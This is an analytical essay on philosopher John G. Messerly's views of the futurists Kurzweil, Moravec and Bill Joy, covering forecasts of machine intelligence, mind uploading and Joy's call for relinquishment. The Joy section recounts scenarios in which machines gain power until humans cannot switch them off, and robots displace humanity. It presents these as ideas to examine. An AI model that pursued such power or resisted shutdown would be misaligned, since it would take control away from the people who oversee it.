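# John G. Messerly on Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Bill Joy

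## Who Messerly is and what he wrote about the three futurists

John G. Messerly is an American philosopher who writes the blog *Reason and Meaning*. In a book, magazine essays and the blog, he has explained three competing views of the future of technology to general readers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects technological change to accelerate until it transforms human life. The roboticist Hans Moravec expects robots to surpass people and welcomes them as humanity's children. The computer scientist Bill Joy fears that the same technologies could wipe people out, and in 2000 he called for a halt to the most dangerous of them. Messerly agrees much more with Kurzweil and Moravec than with Joy, but he is less sure than they are that things will turn out well.

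### Career and publications

Messerly received his doctorate in philosophy in 1992 and has taught at St. Louis University and the University of Texas at Austin, according to *John G. Messerly*, a May 2019 profile on the life-extension website liveforever.club. The profile also links him to a research group on evolution, cognition and complexity at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a nonprofit think tank that favours using technology for social progress. His scholarly work includes a book on the idea of evolution in Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who studied how children learn to think, and a chapter on Piaget's biology in the *Cambridge Companion to Piaget*. He still writes about evolution, but now asks what people can learn about meaning in life from trends in technological and cosmic evolution, and he discusses the futurists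 largely in connection with that question.

His main book for general readers is *The Meaning of Life: Religious, Philosophical, Transhumanist, and Scientific Perspectives* (paperback 2013). It covers nearly 100 thinkers, according to one reader's long online review. Messerly sorts them by their answers. Some think life has no meaning, some think the question makes no sense or has no answer, some look to a god, and the rest find or make meaning in the natural world. The last third of the book is about death, and in the final chapters Messerly argues for defeating it, with Kurzweil among the writers he discusses. His blog covers the same issues in shorter pieces. Oxford University Press includes the blog on a page of links for students, along with the meaning-of-life entries from two standard online encyclopaedias of philosophy.

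These shorter pieces take up one or more of the futurists by name:

- *I'm glad the future doesn't need us* (2003), subtitled "a critique of Joy's pessimistic futurism", came out in June 2003 in *SIGCAS Computers and Society*, a periodical on the social effects of computing.
- *Death should be optional* (2014) ran in the online magazine Salon on 16 November 2014 and mentions all three men. It is the only article by Messerly on Salon's author page for him.
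- *How Science Can Make Us Immortal* (2016), an IEET article of 12 February 2016, draws on Kurzweil and Moravec.
- "Critique of Bill Joy's 'Why the future doesn't need us'" went up on the blog five days later, on 17 February 2016.

Two other IEET essays, *Cosmic Evolution and the Meaning of Life* (2015) and *Is Transhumanism A Religion?* (2018), present his view of the technological future in general.

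Messerly reuses his own text, so the date on one of his essays is a poor guide to when he reached the view in it. *Death should be optional* was in circulation before Salon ran it. *The Goal is This*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, quotes it at length as an article from earlier that year, and a reader's comment under the post is dated 8 November. A sentence in Messerly's article about the defeat of death obliterating the world-views that people have lived by also appears in the book. In both 2014 and 2018 he wrote that there is "no risk-free way to proceed".

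### Where summary ends and verdict begins

In much of his writing, Messerly summarises a thinker's views, often in a single paragraph, and then gives his own opinion of them. The Salon essay is a good example because in it he summarises the views of people he disagrees with.

Messerly discusses three opponents of radical life extension. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, fears that biotechnology will become a substitute for the traditional virtues, and he calls mortality a blessing in disguise. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama expects unequal access to enhancement to undermine liberal democracy, and he urges humility about altering human nature when nobody knows the consequences. The writer Bill McKibben admits that a technological utopia is attractive but would not trade the smell of leaves and the colours of autumn for a godlike existence. Messerly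 gives each man a paragraph that roughly conveys his view, and adds two objections of his own in brackets. He points out that in vitro fertilisation, which Kass opposed early on, had none of the effects Kass predicted, and he responds to Fukuyama that there is already plenty of inequality.

Messerly then gives his own opinions, starting with a paragraph that opens, "There is a lot to say against all these views". He asks why these thinkers hold human nature sacred. He argues that it is the product of mutation and selection, that it has a bloody history, and that people can surely do better.

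Messerly clearly separates report from judgment, which is a virtue in a populariser, but his judgment is less careful than his summaries. He answers Kass, Fukuyama and McKibben as if they all relied on the sanctity of human nature, a premise that fits Kass much better than the others. Fukuyama's worry about unequal access would stand even if human nature were not sacred. Messerly answers it only with the remark in brackets, and the existence of inequality today hardly shows that a far wider gap would be harmless. McKibben is mostly stating a preference. Messerly concedes that the technologies that might end death also bring robotic police and unmanned aircraft, but he immediately adds that every course carries risk, which is true but doesn't help anyone choose between courses.

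Near the start of the essay, Messerly says that, as a non-scientist, he is "not qualified to evaluate scientific claims" about what science can do, and he claims only that plausible scenarios for overcoming death now exist. A few paragraphs later, though, he writes of the "virtual inevitability" of advanced technologies to extend life, which is hard to reconcile with his disclaimer. Readers who take the disclaimer seriously have no reason to accept the inevitability on his word, and have to check whether the arguments of Kurzweil, Moravec and the others support it.

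### The futurists and their vocabulary

Kurzweil is an American inventor whose work includes the first reading machine for the blind. His main books on the future are *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

In a review of *The Singularity Is Near* for *Philosophy Now*, James Williams credits the mathematician John von Neumann with first applying the word "singularity" to the effects of technology. He also quotes Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity as a coming period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". This definition doesn't require machines to reach any particular level of intelligence, and it would cover a catastrophe as well as a golden age. Kurzweil argues separately that the change will come soon and that people will want it. He bases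 the timing on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance helps to make the next. According to a Cato Institute review of his latest book, he expects human thinking to merge directly with digital technology.

Moravec, born in Austria in 1948, is a roboticist long associated with Carnegie Mellon University. He co-founded the robotics company Seegrid in 2003. His books on the future are *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot*, which is dated 1999 but listed under 1998 in his Carnegie Mellon CV.

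Moravec calls intelligent machines "mind children" and sees them as humanity's offspring and heirs. In *Robot* (1999), he writes that they will "grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values". He thinks many of our biological descendants will want to follow them and will become "ex humans" through mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer.

Messerly's notion of transferring a mind is wider than uploading it to a computer. In the Salon essay he imagines a dying person who can have their consciousness moved into a younger cloned body, a genetically engineered one, a robot or a virtual reality. Only the last two need a computer to carry the mind. According to the summary on liveforever.club, the 2016 IEET article also says people might overcome the body's biological limits, upload consciousness into a virtual world, or move the brain's contents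 into an engineered or robotic body. Every version of the transfer assumes that the person who wakes up afterward is the same person as before, which philosophers dispute.

Joy co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems in 1982 and, according to Edge's short biography *Bill Joy*, was its chief scientist until 2003. His one major text on the subject is *Why the future doesn't need us*, which *Wired* magazine published in April 2000. In it, he traces his unease to the day in autumn 1998 when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar.

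The remaining term is transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, Max More repeats his 1990 definition, which describes carrying the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form, guided by "life-promoting principles and values". He also cites the *Transhumanist FAQ* of 2003, which emphasises ending ageing, enhancing human abilities and making the means widely available. Messerly's wording in the Salon essay is close to the FAQ's but more sweeping. He says transhumanists affirm that it is possible and desirable to eliminate ageing and overcome "all other human limitations". He leaves out the FAQ's point about wide availability, which is a pity because it was the obvious reply to Fukuyama.

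Messerly explains transhumanism as an extension of humanism. Transhumanists agree with humanists that people matter and that reason, freedom and tolerance improve the world. They add that humans are at an early stage of their development and can direct the next stage themselves, with stronger tools than schooling. They use the term "post-human" for a being changed so much that nobody would recognise it as human. Messerly shares this outlook. Borrowing Moravec's phrase, he imagines "our mind children" weeping, in some robotic way, over how short human lives used to be.

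### Three questions inside "optimism"

Calling a futurist an optimist or a pessimist combines three separate questions: whether superhuman machines will come, whether their coming would be good, and whether people can steer it. In a 2003 subtitle, Messerly described Joy's futurism as pessimistic, and it is natural to call Kurzweil and Moravec optimists, but someone can be hopeful about one of these questions and gloomy about another.

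The three men largely agree that machines as intelligent as humans are coming. Kurzweil expects human-level artificial intelligence by 2029. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview listed by Elon University, Moravec gave 2040 as the date for robots as smart as people. Joy thinks such machines are likely enough to fear. Messerly recognizes this at the start of the Salon essay, where he separates Joy from the dissenters who think technology is very unlikely to defeat death and groups him with people who find the technologies feasible but "morally reprehensible". That phrase fits Joy only loosely, because he stresses danger from his opening lines. Messerly also introduces Kurzweil and Moravec here simply as thinkers who foresee an end to death, but Moravec also predicts that robots will replace humans as the dominant form of life on Earth.

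Joy thinks this would be bad because these technologies threaten to make humans an endangered species. Kurzweil thinks it would be good, with dangers to manage along the way. Moravec also thinks it would be good, but he means something different by that. He told *Wired* that the robots will continue humanity, and that they no more mean its extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. Someone who doesn't already see the robots as family could accept all of Moravec's predictions and still conclude that Joy was right to be afraid.

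The order of the three men changes when they are ranked by how far they think people can steer technology. Kurzweil (2000), replying to Joy in the trade weekly *Interactive Week*, held that the developments are inevitable but still need ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He seems to think people can influence how the technologies arrive but not whether they do. Moravec thinks people have less influence. In Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he sees "no alternative but retirement" for human beings and says the skill lies in retiring gracefully. Joy proposed relinquishment, which means no longer developing technologies that are too dangerous to have or pursuing some kinds of knowledge. Nikola Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, quotes him calling this "the only realistic alternative" and sums up his later TED talk in a headline saying that we can't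 pick the future but can steer it.

Joy, the pessimist of the group, gives human choice the largest role, and Moravec, who is optimistic about nearly everything, gives it the smallest. This ranking is provisional, because Joy could recommend relinquishment without much expecting people to adopt it, and Kurzweil's guidelines might steer technology a good deal or very little, depending on who enforces them.

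## The optimistic case: Kurzweil's forecasts and Moravec's mind children

Kurzweil regards the coming technologies as inevitable because he thinks they follow from trends that anyone can measure. He started measuring as an inventor. Most inventions fail, he thinks, because their timing is wrong, so he built models of how fast computers, memory and communications were improving, and used them to guess what the world would look like by the time he had a product ready. Later he ran the models decades ahead. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, a short piece for the website Edge, sets out the resulting argument in four steps:

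1. Computing power grows exponentially. Kurzweil has it doubling every year, and he thinks the growth began long before the microchip. Relays replaced electromechanical calculators, then came vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and computers kept improving throughout.
2. Cheap hardware will match the brain. He estimates that a brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second, and he expects $1,000 to buy that much computing in about twenty years, which means around 2021.
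3. The brain will supply the software. Brain scanning is improving exponentially too. Within thirty years Kurzweil expects researchers to have a complete map of the brain and a mathematical model of each region, and engineers to rebuild its methods in machines.
4. People will merge with the machines. Robots the size of blood cells, which he calls nanobots, will reach the brain through its capillaries and link its neurons to artificial intelligence. A brain with a hundred trillion connections will end up with a million times as many.

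Kurzweil concedes that the software is the controversial part, and that without it we would have only "an extremely fast calculator". As evidence that it will come, he cites researchers' models of several dozen brain regions and the implants doctors already give patients for deafness and Parkinson's disease. But a device that sends a useful signal into the brain is far from a map of the whole organ, and his thirty-year timeline is an extrapolation.

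He also expects machines to surpass people soon after catching up with them. A machine can pass on whatever it has learned, whereas a person who knows French can't copy it into someone else's head. Kurzweil thinks a machine could complete a twenty-year education in a few weeks and then share what it learned.

Kurzweil's dates have narrowed. His first book, written in the 1980s, predicted that machines would match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. According to Penguin's *Ray Kurzweil*, his publisher's page about him, he first gave 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*. In 2001 he placed the Singularity just before the middle of the century. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he expects AI to exceed human level by the end of this decade and people to link their brains to it by 2045. Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary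 of the same book, gives 2045 as the year of the Singularity. Because 2029 and 2045 are dates for different events, Kurzweil could be right about human-level AI even if he is badly wrong about the merger.

### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil applies the law of accelerating returns to much more than computing. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he claims that the overall rate of technological progress doubles every decade (Kurzweil, 2005). He thinks people miss this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so they judge the next fifty years by the last fifty. His example is a lake whose owner goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1 per cent of the water. Seven doublings later, the pads cover the whole lake and the fish have died.

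From the ten-year doubling he concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. The sum is easy to check. Let progress run at one year per calendar year in 2000. The rate is then 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. If every decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the total is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

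The doubling doesn't require that choice, though. Counting every decade at its opening rate gives 10 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 10,230 years, and letting the rate grow smoothly gives about 14,760. Kurzweil seems to use the more generous end-of-decade rates elsewhere too. He recalls a Nobel laureate who thought self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off. Kurzweil agreed that they needed a hundred years of work at the current rate, but said the work would take only twenty-five calendar years. End-of-decade counting gives that figure (20 + 40 + 40 = 100), while smooth growth gives thirty years.

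His comparison between centuries is more robust. He expects about a thousand times as much progress in the twenty-first century as in the twentieth, and this ratio holds whichever way he counts, because each decade runs 1,024 times as fast as the same decade a hundred years earlier. But it depends on the doubling time. If the rate of progress doubles every twenty years instead of every ten, even the generous method gives 1,240 years of progress for the century instead of 20,460.

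The doubling time is also hard to establish. Anyone can count calculations per dollar, but the rate of "paradigm shift" depends on which inventions one counts as paradigm shifts. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the twentieth century's progress equaled twenty-five years at the current rate, and in 2005 he lowered the figure to about twenty. The 20,000-year figure illustrates how exponential growth behaves, but it is too uncertain to support a precise claim about history.

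### Whether the trend will last, and whether it leads anywhere

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, can't hold forever, because transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms. Human Life Review, an American journal, cites Charles Leiserson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thinks the law lost its predictive power around 2016. In 2001 Kurzweil had already predicted that transistors would stop shrinking in about twelve years and that three-dimensional chips would then take over, just as transistors took over when engineers could make vacuum tubes no smaller. He points out that the brain uses very slow components but works in three dimensions, with all its connections computing at once.

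That is a good reason to think the physical limits are a long way off, and even *Human Life Review* accepts that quantum computing and other advances support his broader thesis. It's a weaker reason to trust his dates, because four earlier shifts between technologies give little basis for predicting when the next will come. A ten-year delay between technologies would barely show on a graph of the whole century, but it could easily push a forecast from 2029 to 2039.

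Other critics object to the direction Kurzweil sees in history. He divides the past and future into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of people with machines, and a final epoch in which "the universe wakes up". He calls the acceleration part of human destiny. Bess, in *Appendix L*, a commentary on Kurzweil, compares this to an acorn growing into an oak. He admits that the story is attractive because it gives order and meaning to scattered events, but he thinks history probably has no predetermined end and that humanity's future is "frighteningly open-ended".

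Kurzweil could give up the claim that evolution has a goal and keep his forecast, because the law of accelerating returns depends on each advance helping with the next. But he would lose any assurance that the process leads somewhere good.

On this question Messerly is closer to Bess than to Kurzweil. In his 2015 essay on cosmic evolution, he wrote that he had earlier concluded that the process leaves him awestruck, but that there are good reasons to doubt that "a more meaningful reality is unfolding". His peers generally told him he had been too cautious.

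Messerly is much less cautious about the technology. According to liveforever.club's summary of his 2016 article on immortality, exponential growth in computing power will make it possible to upload consciousness into a virtual reality. The summary leaves out the work of understanding the brain, which Kurzweil himself treats as the difference between a mind and a fast calculator. It also includes the claim that many respectable scientists now believe humans can overcome death. Messerly is a philosopher who disclaims scientific expertise, so it is natural for him to appeal to scientists, but this gives readers no way to judge whether Kurzweil's schedule is realistic. As far as these pieces show, Messerly thinks Kurzweil is right about what technology can do for human lifespans, but that the universe may not be heading anywhere in particular.

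### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec had reached a similar date by a different route. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, starts from the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because it was the best-understood large part of the nervous system. The retina takes in light through about 100 million photocells, picks out spots, lines and motion, and sends the results to the brain along a million nerve fibres. Each fibre delivers about ten results per second. Programmers had already written computer-vision programs that did similar jobs, and those programs needed at least 100 instructions per result. So a computer that does the retina's work must execute

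1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

Moravec then scales up from the retina to the whole brain, which has about 1,000 times as many neurons but 100,000 times the volume. He picks 10,000 as a compromise, which puts the brain at 10 trillion instructions per second. In 1989 that was 10,000 times the power of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer, and a million times the power of a desktop machine. But the cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years since the start of the century. At that rate, he expected a supercomputer to match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer to do so in forty, or about 2029.

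The estimate could be far off. Moravec has to assume that the rest of the brain works roughly as the retina does, and that a program that finds edges and motion does everything important that the retina does. But on an exponential trend, such errors change the forecast date relatively little. If computing power grows a thousandfold every twenty years, needing ten times as much of it delays the date by less than seven years. Kurzweil's figure for the brain is 2,000 times larger than Moravec's, which would add about twenty-two years on Moravec's trend, but Kurzweil also assumes faster growth.

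In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec (1999) raised his estimate of the required computing power tenfold, to 100 trillion instructions per second, and predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. The higher requirement explains only a few of the extra years, so he had probably also become less confident about software or robotics.

Moravec never thought hardware was enough. He planned to develop the software by repeating the evolution of animals, building machines that see and move in the real world and adding abilities a few at a time. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) ranked the best computer-controlled robots of the day with the simpler invertebrates and thought a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade could make robots as capable as reptiles.

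The robots in *After Life* start in factories and then move into homes. They learn from internal signals of success and trouble, so an owner can train a robot not to vacuum in an occupied room by shouting "bad!" when it does. By about 2020 they can rehearse events in a simulated world, which Moravec calls dreaming. By 2030 they acquire advanced reasoning from the conventional AI industry. After that they design their own successors, and culture no longer depends on biological evolution.

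Moravec calls these machines mind children, and in a passage from *Mind Children* that The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes, he describes a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He still finds this hopeful. In an extract from his 1995 *Wired* interview that Elon University lists, he said that robots are much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are.

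### The robot surgeon and the surviving original

Moravec admits he would be disappointed to spend a long life listening to superintelligent machines explain their discoveries to him in baby talk. He thinks genetic engineering wouldn't help much, because a redesigned human would still be made of protein and slow neurons, "just a second-rate kind of robot". Moving the brain into a robot body would leave its intelligence as limited as before. So he looks for a way to move the mind out of the brain.

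Moravec imagines a patient who lies awake while a robot surgeon places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The hand scans the top few millimetres of tissue, and the surgeon writes a program that simulates them. While the patient holds down a button, the program's signals replace those of the real tissue, and the patient should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the layer below. This continues until the skull is empty and the old body dies, and the simulation then wakes up in a new body.

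The patient survives this operation only if pattern identity is true. On this view, a person is a pattern of information or process, whatever matter carries it. Kurzweil holds much the same view and calls himself a "patternist". He observes that the particles in his brain and body change within weeks while their pattern continues.

In a variation on Moravec's procedure, the surgeon simulates each layer of the brain but removes nothing, and at the end lets the old brain start working again. The computer holds the same program as in Moravec's version. The patient sits up, and somebody in a new body also claims to be the patient. If the right pattern is enough to make someone the patient, both of them are. But they can lead different lives, and one person can't be two people.

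Suppose the surgeon then offers to destroy the old brain. Few patients would agree on the grounds that their pattern is safe in the simulation across the room. Yet the outcome would be almost the same as in Moravec's original operation, with a running simulation and no brain. His story is persuasive largely because the surgeon destroys the brain as the operation proceeds, so the patient never exists alongside a finished copy.

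A defender could reply that gradual replacement is different because the patient never loses consciousness and bodies replace their matter all the time. But a body doesn't leave a spare brain behind when it does this. Moravec also can't rely on gradual change alone, because he accepts quicker transfers and backups that restore a person after a fatal accident. Kurzweil goes further. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he says that if he dies before 2029 he will leave instructions for robots to scan his frozen corpse and bring back a version of him. No continuous process would connect him to that version. They would share only a pattern, provided freezing had preserved it.

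Moravec knows that copies are possible and doesn't mind them. He imagines someone beaming their mind to a neutron star while the original stays active at home, which produces "two separate versions of you". He can make this consistent by giving up strict identity and saying that people should care only about whether someone suitably like them carries on. Some philosophers defend that position, but he had set out to find something else, a way for "you and I, personally" to take part in the future. By the end of the article, the people he imagines have exchanged so many memories that they mostly remember other people's lives, and Moravec expects life, death and identity to "lose their present meaning".

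The button test also doesn't prove that the simulation is conscious. If the simulation sends the right signals, the patient will report that nothing has changed, because those signals control what the patient says. Kurzweil himself thinks that no scientific test can settle whether a machine is conscious.

The mathematician Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books, rejects the premise that thinking is merely a complicated computation, and complains that people who resist it risk being called "unscientific". But he accepts that anyone who holds it seems bound to expect computers to overtake every human ability.

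Penrose's objection is a bigger problem for Moravec's hope that people could survive as machines than for his hope that robots will succeed humanity. Robots could succeed humanity without any inner experience, as long as they can do what people do, and better machines would be good evidence that they can. But a machine that behaves perfectly and feels nothing would be no use to the patient on the operating table, who wants to survive.

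Messerly's examples of moving consciousness into clones, robots and virtual worlds all raise the problem of the surviving original. He shares Moravec's hope of escaping death, but does not discuss robots displacing people in the Salon essay. The 2016 article, as summarized by liveforever.club, is franker about how different the future might be, with its prediction that our descendants will resemble us about as much as we resemble the amino acids we came from.

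This is odd in an article about immortality, since nobody thinks amino acids became immortal by turning into people. If the gap is that wide, humanity's heirs might be magnificent, but it's hard to see in what sense any of us would have survived, or why they would share our goals and values, as Moravec expects them to. Messerly's agreement with Moravec is easier to defend as a hope for successors than as a hope for personal survival.

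### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

The headline of The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* ends with "Sort Of", which seems fair. Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI looks good. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has for years put the chance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across the usual range of mental tasks, at about 50 per cent by 2028. Legg's standard may be lower than Kurzweil's, but Kurzweil's decades-old forecast is now well within the range that a leading AI researcher takes seriously.

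The research group Epoch AI has found that the price of a given level of AI performance is also falling, much faster than either futurist's trend. Those trends are for the price of computing, which drops about 1.4-fold a year in Moravec's and twofold in Kurzweil's. Epoch measures the price of a result, which better software can also reduce. Still, its finding is evidence against the view that progress would stall when Moore's law ran into trouble.

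Kurzweil's law depends on each advance helping to make the next, but falling costs don't show that AI is speeding up its own development. They would also fall if human researchers did all the work.

Neither futurist expected AI to develop the way it has, either. Developers trained today's leading models on enormous amounts of text and other data, without the complete map of the brain that Kurzweil thought would supply the software. Moravec wrote in 1989 that neural networks seemed best at simple learning tasks of the kind that slugs can manage. But he predicted that "superb intellectual capabilities" would be on sale by 2030, which now looks like one of his better forecasts.

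The robots Moravec forecast came more slowly. In 1989 he thought inexpensive general-purpose robots should be possible by about 2000. In December 1999 he could point to an experimental vehicle that had crossed the United States in 1995, driving itself more than 95 per cent of the way, but he described the new abilities of robots as only "coming close to commercial viability". We can't use the falling price of computer answers to exam questions to predict when a robot will be able to clean a bathroom, one of the jobs he had in mind.

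Uploading is further behind. Nobody has uploaded a person, and Kurzweil predicted a complete map of the brain within thirty years, by 2031. He also wrote a manual for reaching that future, *Transcend*, with the physician Terry Grossman. According to The New York Review of Books, it holds out the promise of living forever but consists mostly of advice on diet, exercise and preventive medicine.

Kurzweil could answer that superhuman AI will soon do the neuroscience for us. It might, if a shortage of intelligence is holding the work back. But if the delay comes from the time it takes to build scanners and experiment on living brains, the merger could come decades after 2045 even if human-level AI arrives on schedule in 2029.

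## Bill Joy's warning and Messerly's reply

The forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec frightened Joy because he took them seriously. In autumn 1998 he was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and he and Searle resumed an argument from the conference. Kurzweil said people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record of imagining and building new technology. Even if Searle was right, a robot wouldn't need to be conscious to take people's place.

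Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and one passage troubled Joy most. It assumes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two outcomes. If the machines make their own decisions, they can gain power without seizing it or being deliberately given it. People let them decide more and more because the results are better, until society is too complex for humans to run and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". If a small elite keeps control, it no longer needs anyone else's labour. It might kill everyone else, use propaganda to lower the birth rate until they die out, or look after them like domestic animals.

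Kurzweil's readers don't learn until the next page that Theodore Kaczynski wrote this. Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy calls the bombings murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to confront it. That seems right, because Kaczynski's crimes don't make it any less plausible that people could drift into dependence.

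Joy found similar material in Moravec's *Robot*. Moravec compares robots to the northern mammals that crossed into South America when the isthmus of Panama rose, and within a few thousand years eliminated almost all the southern marsupials. In a completely free market, he writes, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans couldn't afford to live. He adds that governments could tax the robots' output and support people in style, "perhaps for a long while". Joy quotes this qualification but still thinks Moravec is predicting human extinction. Moravec finds that prospect bearable because he sees the robots as humanity's descendants, but Joy thinks they "would in no sense be our children".

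### From self-replication to relinquishment

Joy worries most about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he abbreviates as GNR. His first premise is that their products can copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, one robot or engineered organism can become many. If replicators doubled in number every hour and never ran short of materials, one would become more than 16 million in a day. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that runaway copying there could, at worst, take down a network, whereas in the physical world it could do far more damage.

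Joy fears that genetic engineering could produce a plague like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, created by a molecular biologist driven mad by the murder of his family. He fears that nanotechnology could produce what its enthusiasts call "gray goo", artificial organisms that outcompete natural ones and destroy the biosphere. He takes this scenario from Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of assemblers, machines that would build things molecule by molecule. He also thinks it is a small step from an intelligent robot to one that makes improved copies of itself.

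Of these dangers, an engineered plague is better founded than gray goo, because viruses already replicate and someone would only have to make one more harmful. Gray goo requires an assembler, a machine that nobody had built when Joy wrote in 2000. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but it had not happened by 2020.

Joy's second premise is that GNR weapons will mainly require knowledge. A nuclear bomb needed rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. Joy expects the new technologies to need neither big facilities nor rare materials, so a small group or even one person could cause what he calls "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He remarks that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

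Joy overstates how easily people could cause a catastrophe when he writes that knowledge alone will be enough. Someone who has read how to grow a virus may still lack the equipment and practical skill. But Joy's argument doesn't depend on these barriers disappearing completely, because if millions of people could cause a catastrophe, only one of them would have to choose to.

Robots could displace people without anyone intending harm. Joy expected that by 2030 manufacturers would be able to mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which implies a doubling every eighteen months. He thought such machines would be powerful enough to realize "the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec". He had also spent his career struggling to make software reliable, and he concluded that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. This is a good reason to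 doubt that a society run by machines would work as planned, but it also casts doubt on whether the machines would arrive by 2030.

Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". These are personal judgments that neither man could have checked against experience. Kurzweil's is still remarkable for an optimist, since it allows for a nearly 50 per cent risk of disaster.

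Joy then considers other solutions. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the colonists might take the danger with them. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological immune system for the planet, but Joy thinks it could malfunction and attack the biosphere. He concludes that relinquishment is the only realistic course.

This is the weakest step in the argument. Joy may be right about Drexler's shield, but defences can be much more modest. Vaccines and systems for spotting outbreaks would make an engineered plague less deadly, and it is hard to believe his claim that the side effects of building defences would be at least as dangerous as the threat. He also never lists what to relinquish, so a scientist who agreed with his whole essay still might not know which experiments to stop. He doesn't want to give up genetic engineering altogether, because he thinks golden rice, a crop engineered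 to contain vitamin A, is probably a good thing.

### The lesson of the atomic bomb

Joy uses the history of nuclear weapons to show how hard it is to stop a project once it is under way. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the American effort to build an atomic bomb because he feared that Hitler might get one first. After Germany surrendered, some physicists thought the work should perhaps stop, but Oppenheimer argued for continuing. Joy suspects that the real reason for continuing was momentum, because the first test was so close. The physicists went ahead with the test even though they had at first worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a danger that a revised calculation put at three in a million.

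After the war, Oppenheimer worked on a report that proposed handing nuclear weapons work to an international agency. Joy describes this proposal as a form of relinquishment. A plan based on the report went to the United Nations in June 1946, but the members never adopted it. The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949.

Joy thinks genetics, nanotechnology and robotics will be harder to control than nuclear weapons were. Inspectors could measure the radioactivity from a nuclear test, and governments could separate military from commercial uses fairly well. Companies are developing the new technologies for profit, the same research has both military and commercial uses, and anyone can copy an idea. These difficulties support Joy's alarm, but they also weaken his proposal to give up the technologies. Governments couldn't agree to give up nuclear weapons when cheating was comparatively easy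 to detect, so they seem even less likely to agree to give up genetics.

Joy cites biological weapons as a technology that nations have already given up. The United States abandoned its programme unilaterally, reasoning that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily duplicate them. An international convention followed in 1972. Joy calls this a "shining example", but the Soviet Union signed the convention and went on to run a huge secret weapons programme. The American reasoning still holds, however. A country that declines to invent something easily copied is safer even if its rivals cheat, because it has not done the hard part for them.

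### Messerly's reasons for rejecting the warning

Messerly titled his 2003 reply to Joy "I'm glad the future doesn't need us". The title could mean he is glad that machines will relieve people of work, or that something better will replace them. His 2014 Salon essay suggests a milder meaning, which doesn't involve the future without people that Joy feared. In the essay, Messerly says he longs to live forever, and he wants people to outgrow human nature by living long enough to accumulate more memories, skills and intelligence. He could be glad that the future doesn't need people to stay as they are and still want to live in it.

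Messerly names Joy only once in the Salon essay and argues mostly against people who object to ending death. Several of his arguments also apply to Joy's premises, with mixed success.

Messerly expects people who dislike life-extending technologies to get used to them, as they got used to earlier ones. If he is right, Joy has less reason to fear that merging with machines would make people lose their humanity. Joy had already heard the same reply over dinner from Danny Hillis, a computer designer he greatly respected, who told him that the changes would come gradually and people would adapt. This didn't reassure Joy, and it shouldn't have, because in Kaczynski's scenario people lose control by getting used to each small step, and people can't adapt to a plague that kills them.

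Messerly also argues that if a pill stops ageing, people should be free to take it or to refuse it and die. This is a good argument against banning the pill. But Joy's case for restraint depends on harm to others, and people's freedom to make choices about their own lives doesn't give them the right to build something that could kill their neighbours. Messerly would need to show that society can have the pill without spreading the knowledge that makes a plague possible, or that the pill is worth the added risk.

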